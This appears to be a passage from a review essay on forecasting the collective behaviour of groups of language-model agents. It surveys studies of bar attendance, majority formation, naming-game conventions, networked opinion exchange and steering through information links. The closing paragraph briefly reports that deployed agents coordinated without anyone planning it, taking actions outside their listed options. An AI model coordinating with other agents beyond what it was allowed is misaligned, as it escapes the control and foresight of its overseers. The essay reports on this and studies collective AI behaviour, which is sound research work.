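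Their data also count against the explanation that the agents acted in unison. In runs with three agents and room for one, they measured how independent the agents' choices were, on a scale where 3 means uncorrelated. Coin tossers scored 2.80 and groups of language-model agents between 2.88 and 2.98. Most of these groups overcrowded the bar because each agent went too often, and the wording of the instructions largely determined how often that was:

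| Personality in all three agents' instructions | Rounds with an overcrowded bar |
|---|---|
| Cautious, prefers to avoid crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Believes that patterns repeat | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

The "tribes" that Mori and Johnson describe the agents as forming are statistical clusters of agents from 43 separate runs, and most of these agents never met.

### The majority force

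Statistical physicists try to summarise each agent by a few measured numbers and derive the group's behaviour from them. Suppose that every agent says yes or no, and let m be the share saying yes minus the share saying no, so m is 0.2 when 60 per cent say yes. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, fits language-model agents with a formula from the physics of magnets. If the agents have no preference of their own and each sees the whole group, the formula becomes

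probability of saying yes = ½ × (1 + tanh(F × m))

The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. F is the *majority force*, which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. In a large group, the next value of m is then tanh(F × m), so the group can come to rest only where

m = tanh(F × m)

Starting from a 60/40 split, two different forces give these results:

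| Round | m when F = 0.8 | m when F = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.86 |

Each round multiplies a small majority by about F. When F is 0.8, the majority fades, and an exact tie (m = 0) is the only resting point. When F is 1.5, a tie is still a resting point, but any small majority grows until about 93 per cent of the agents agree. A majority therefore lasts only when F is above 1, which makes F a control parameter. Researchers who have measured F can predict whether an evenly divided group will form a majority, but not which side will win.

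The force may depend on the size of the group. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* that De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia showed that language-model agents can agree on an arbitrary choice between two options only below a critical group size, which differs between models. In the equation, the force would fall to 1 at the critical size.

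This limit may have more to do with reading than with social influence. When agents read everyone's opinion from a list, a longer list makes it harder to tell which side is ahead, and an agent that misjudges the majority can't follow it. An experimenter could test this by giving the agents the totals instead of the list. If the critical size then rose sharply, the original limit would measure how well the model reads long lists, and a forecaster would have to measure it again for every new model and every way of presenting the opinions.

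### Agreement without influence

A large majority doesn't show that agents have influenced one another, because they may all have favoured the same answer from the start. De Nobili separated these causes by placing copies of one model on a square grid. Each agent saw the answers of its four nearest neighbours and replied yes or no when asked which state it would like. The fitted formula has one number for the neighbours' influence and another for the agent's own preference:

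log-odds of yes = 2 × (preference + influence × (yes neighbours − no neighbours))

For all three models, the preference was much larger than the influence. In llama3.1:8b, at its least random setting, the preference was about 2.8 and the influence about 0.35. An agent whose four neighbours all said no would therefore still say yes about 94 per cent of the time. Another model showed almost no influence at any setting. When De Nobili swapped the words yes and no, the majorities in two of the models reversed almost exactly, as they would if the agents favoured a particular word.

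Agreement among ten copies of such a model is no better evidence than one copy's answer repeated ten times. This matters for systems in which several copies of a model vote, because their designers usually treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. But all three models were small, and De Nobili's question gave the agents no reason to consider their neighbours' opinions. Agents also influence one another more when they exchange reasons.

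### Forecasting groups that exchange reasons

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, ran about 9,600 groups, each with 32 agents using one of four fairly small models. The agents considered either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement that they could accept or reject. To make the agents differ, the researchers gave each one a worked solution to a different maths problem or the profile of a different person. Each agent exchanged messages only with those it was connected to in a network, and each connection was either friendly or unfriendly. In each of eight rounds, the agents read the latest messages, grouped by whether the connection was friendly or unfriendly, then chose an answer again and sent a message giving one reason for it.

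El and colleagues fitted a rule similar to De Nobili's on some questions and tested it on others. In this rule, an agent's log-odds of choosing an answer depend on its own leaning and on its neighbours' answers, with one weight for friendly neighbours and another for unfriendly ones.

Agents rarely changed their answers, so a forecast of "no change" would usually be right but useless. The researchers therefore measured accuracy separately for agents that switched to each of the two answers and agents that kept each one, then averaged the four figures with equal weight. Guessing the next round's answers scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for new questions and new random networks. In the simple baselines, agents keep their first answers, act on their own leanings alone, or follow the average of the whole group.

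| Questions | Model | Rule, next round | Rule, all eight rounds from the start | Best simple baseline, all eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | GPT-4o-mini | 86.3 | 77.2 | 64.0 |
| Political | Gemma-3n-E4B | 75.1 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| Political | Qwen3.5-9B | 78.8 | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Political | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8 | 69.5 | 61.7 |
| Maths | GPT-4o-mini | 85.0 | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| Maths | Gemma-3n-E4B | 80.8 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
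| Maths | Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2 | 64.2 | 61.1 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.4 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

The rule predicts the next round well, but it does less well over a whole run, where its own errors feed into later predictions. Over whole runs on maths problems, it was at most 0.3 points better for Gemma and Llama than a rule that ignored who was connected to whom and used only the group's average.

A version of the rule fitted to GPT-4o-mini on random networks also predicted the next round with at least 85 per cent accuracy on three other kinds of network. In a mixed group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a rule fitted in the same way was about 80 per cent accurate for the next round and just under 70 per cent over a whole run. This result is the best evidence that the approach isn't limited to small models or to groups that all use the same model.

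El and colleagues then used the rule to forecast the shares of groups that would keep their initial majority, reverse it, lose it, form a majority from an even split, or stay split. The predicted shares were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics, and by about 10 at most. The obvious baseline is to predict the same shares as in the groups used for fitting, since most groups keep their initial majority or form one. A single group's result is harder to forecast, because repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended in different categories.

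The fitted weights show why lasting splits are uncommon. A positive weight means that an agent moves towards its neighbour's answer. Friendly neighbours had weights between 0.99 and 3.03 and unfriendly ones between −0.47 and 0.73, so in most cases even unfriendly neighbours attracted agents, only less strongly. Unfriendly neighbours would have to repel agents much more strongly for two opposing camps to stay apart.

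El and colleagues also looked for the boundary between regimes. They varied the randomness of the fitted rule and found the point where the group's average opinion fluctuated most. For every model and both kinds of question, the actual agents were on the less random side of this point, where majorities sustain themselves. This agrees with the growing conviction they observed. However, they didn't vary the randomness of the actual agents, so they haven't shown that those agents would stop forming majorities at the predicted point.

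A forecast can correctly predict that agents will reach a consensus without predicting whether that consensus will be correct. On maths problems, majorities switched from a wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse, and the fitted weights show that neighbours with the correct answer had more influence. On political statements, three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

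### Conventions that a single agent wouldn't predict

Groups can also agree on a convention when neither option is better. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. At every step, two randomly chosen agents each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings. As with the two drivers on the narrow road, the payoffs give no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

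Flint and colleagues found that the language model often provides that reason. They recorded each model's probability of choosing either word after every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate populations. The simulations closely matched runs with the models themselves. In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a single agent's preference, or create one where single agents had none. With the words "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but populations settled on "her" for two models and "his" for the other two.

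Suppose that agents choose "his" and "her" equally often at first, but switch to "her" after one failed match and to "his" only after two. A test of one agent's first choice would find no preference, yet in a group almost every mismatch would increase the use of "her". A forecaster therefore needs to know how the model responds to each history, as well as what it chooses first.

With that information, the forecast can be very precise. Chance matters less as populations grow, and above a certain size every run that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Flint and colleagues also derived equations that predict which word a very large population can settle on. This prediction requires the agents' learned responses as well as their payoffs, so equilibrium analysis alone isn't enough.

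Larger groups became more predictable in the naming game, whereas De Marzo and colleagues found that groups above a critical size couldn't agree. The two findings are compatible because an agent in the naming game meets one other agent at a time and its memory doesn't grow with the population. This fits the idea that the critical size exists because agents in larger groups have to read more opinions. However, large populations of one model did stop agreeing on two of the word pairs.

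De Nobili and colleagues studied a naming game in which each agent keeps a list of words and a listener decides whether to accept a word that another agent proposes. If it accepts, both agents drop all their other words. Let a be the probability of accepting a word already on the list and b the probability of accepting one that isn't. When only two words remain in the population, the researchers' equations predict movement towards agreement if

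3a − 2b > 1

This formula describes the last stage of the game, which a population may take a very long time to reach, so it is a poor guide to the whole process. With the model phi3:14b at its least random setting, a was about 0.75 and b about zero, which easily meets the condition. Yet 150 agents still hadn't agreed after 175,000 interactions, because each had accumulated more than 30 words. At the most random setting, a was about 0.30 and b about 0.04, which fails the condition, but the agents' lists soon shrank to about one word each.

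### What each agent can see

A forecaster who replaces each language model with a simple rule can simulate a large population on a laptop. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) argues that the accuracy of this method depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their individual deviations average out, and having 100 times as many agents cuts the error to a tenth. If they react to different communities or neighbours, an average agent can't represent them, and the error may stop shrinking or even increase as the population grows.

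The error can also stop shrinking as agents are added if they receive slightly different readings of a signal and respond to it nonlinearly, because their average response then differs from the response to the average reading. Itkin tested this with rules fitted to EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. From the fitted responses, he calculated that adding agents would stop reducing the error at about 29 agents for work and 25,000 for spending. As predicted, the error for work was flat between 100 and 3,200 agents. Two of his advance predictions failed, both for a strongly curved response, so the method still needs independent tests.

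Itkin also tested whether the simulated economy's well-known patterns depended on how households behaved. He found that Okun's law, a link between unemployment and economic output, appears even when households follow a rule with no behavioural content, because it follows from the model's accounting. People often cite the simulation for reproducing this law. The Phillips curve, a link between unemployment and inflation, did depend on how the households made decisions.

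An operator may be able to change what agents see without changing their payoffs, so information may be one of Holland's lever points. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small model played six games for 20 rounds. Every agent saw its own history and a summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added as many as 90 links, each letting one agent see another's past actions.

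More links tended to raise the group's total payoff, or leave it unchanged, in three games where copying others usually helps. They tended to lower it in El Farol and in two games about contributing to a shared pool. In one of the shared-pool games, the group did best with no links. Agents in El Farol reacted to what they saw by avoiding it, and if many avoid the same crowd at once, attendance falls too far. In the experiments that Kets reviewed, extra information sometimes hurt people too.

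This pattern across six games is weaker evidence than it seems, because only four of them clearly test Ilami and Heydari's account. In one of the three games where links should help, the agents coordinated well under any arrangement, so links could hardly make a difference. One of the shared-pool games pays nothing unless contributions reach a threshold, and Ilami and Heydari acknowledge that links could either spread free-riding or help the group reach the threshold.

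They also compared different arrangements of 40 links. The arrangement mattered only in games where information could do harm. In those games, two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge did worst, apparently because bad habits became entrenched within a cluster, while a well-mixed network was safer.

Ilami and Heydari recommend asking which behaviour greater visibility will spread before deciding how much to reveal. Their advice is more specific than anything Holland said about where to find a lever point. But the payoffs don't determine which behaviour will spread, so the operator has to watch the agents first. Because the links stayed in place until the end of the game, the experiment also doesn't show whether one brief intervention can have a lasting effect, as a vaccine does.

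### From experiments to deployed agents

Most of these agents had only two options, such as yes or no, go or stay, or one word or another. This may explain why so many of the groups settled. Galla and Farmer found high-dimensional chaos among players with 50 moves each, and a group choosing between two answers has far fewer ways to behave. Forecasters' success with these groups is therefore weak evidence that they could predict agents that write software or negotiate contracts.

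The results also depend on the model. Populations of different models settled on opposite conventions. Most of the experiments used small models or models that companies have since replaced. A company that updates its agents may have to measure their responses again, even if their instructions and payoffs haven't changed.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle because nobody can test every phrasing. De Nobili and colleagues report that, in the grid experiment, rewording the question changed the fitted numbers but left the overall behaviour similar. That result alone would favour predicting patterns over making point forecasts. But replacing "bar" with "library" did change the pattern, so a forecaster can't assume that patterns will stay the same when the wording changes.

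El and colleagues tested the rule on new questions, new networks and a mixed group, which is more demanding than the tests in most of the other studies. But their agents always did the same kind of task under nearly the same instructions. A stronger test would fit the rule to agents doing one kind of task and use it to predict their behaviour in another.

Deployed agents can also do things that no experimenter listed as an option. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had coordinated without anyone planning it. A rule fitted to agents that choose between two permitted answers can't predict such actions, because they aren't among its possible outcomes.
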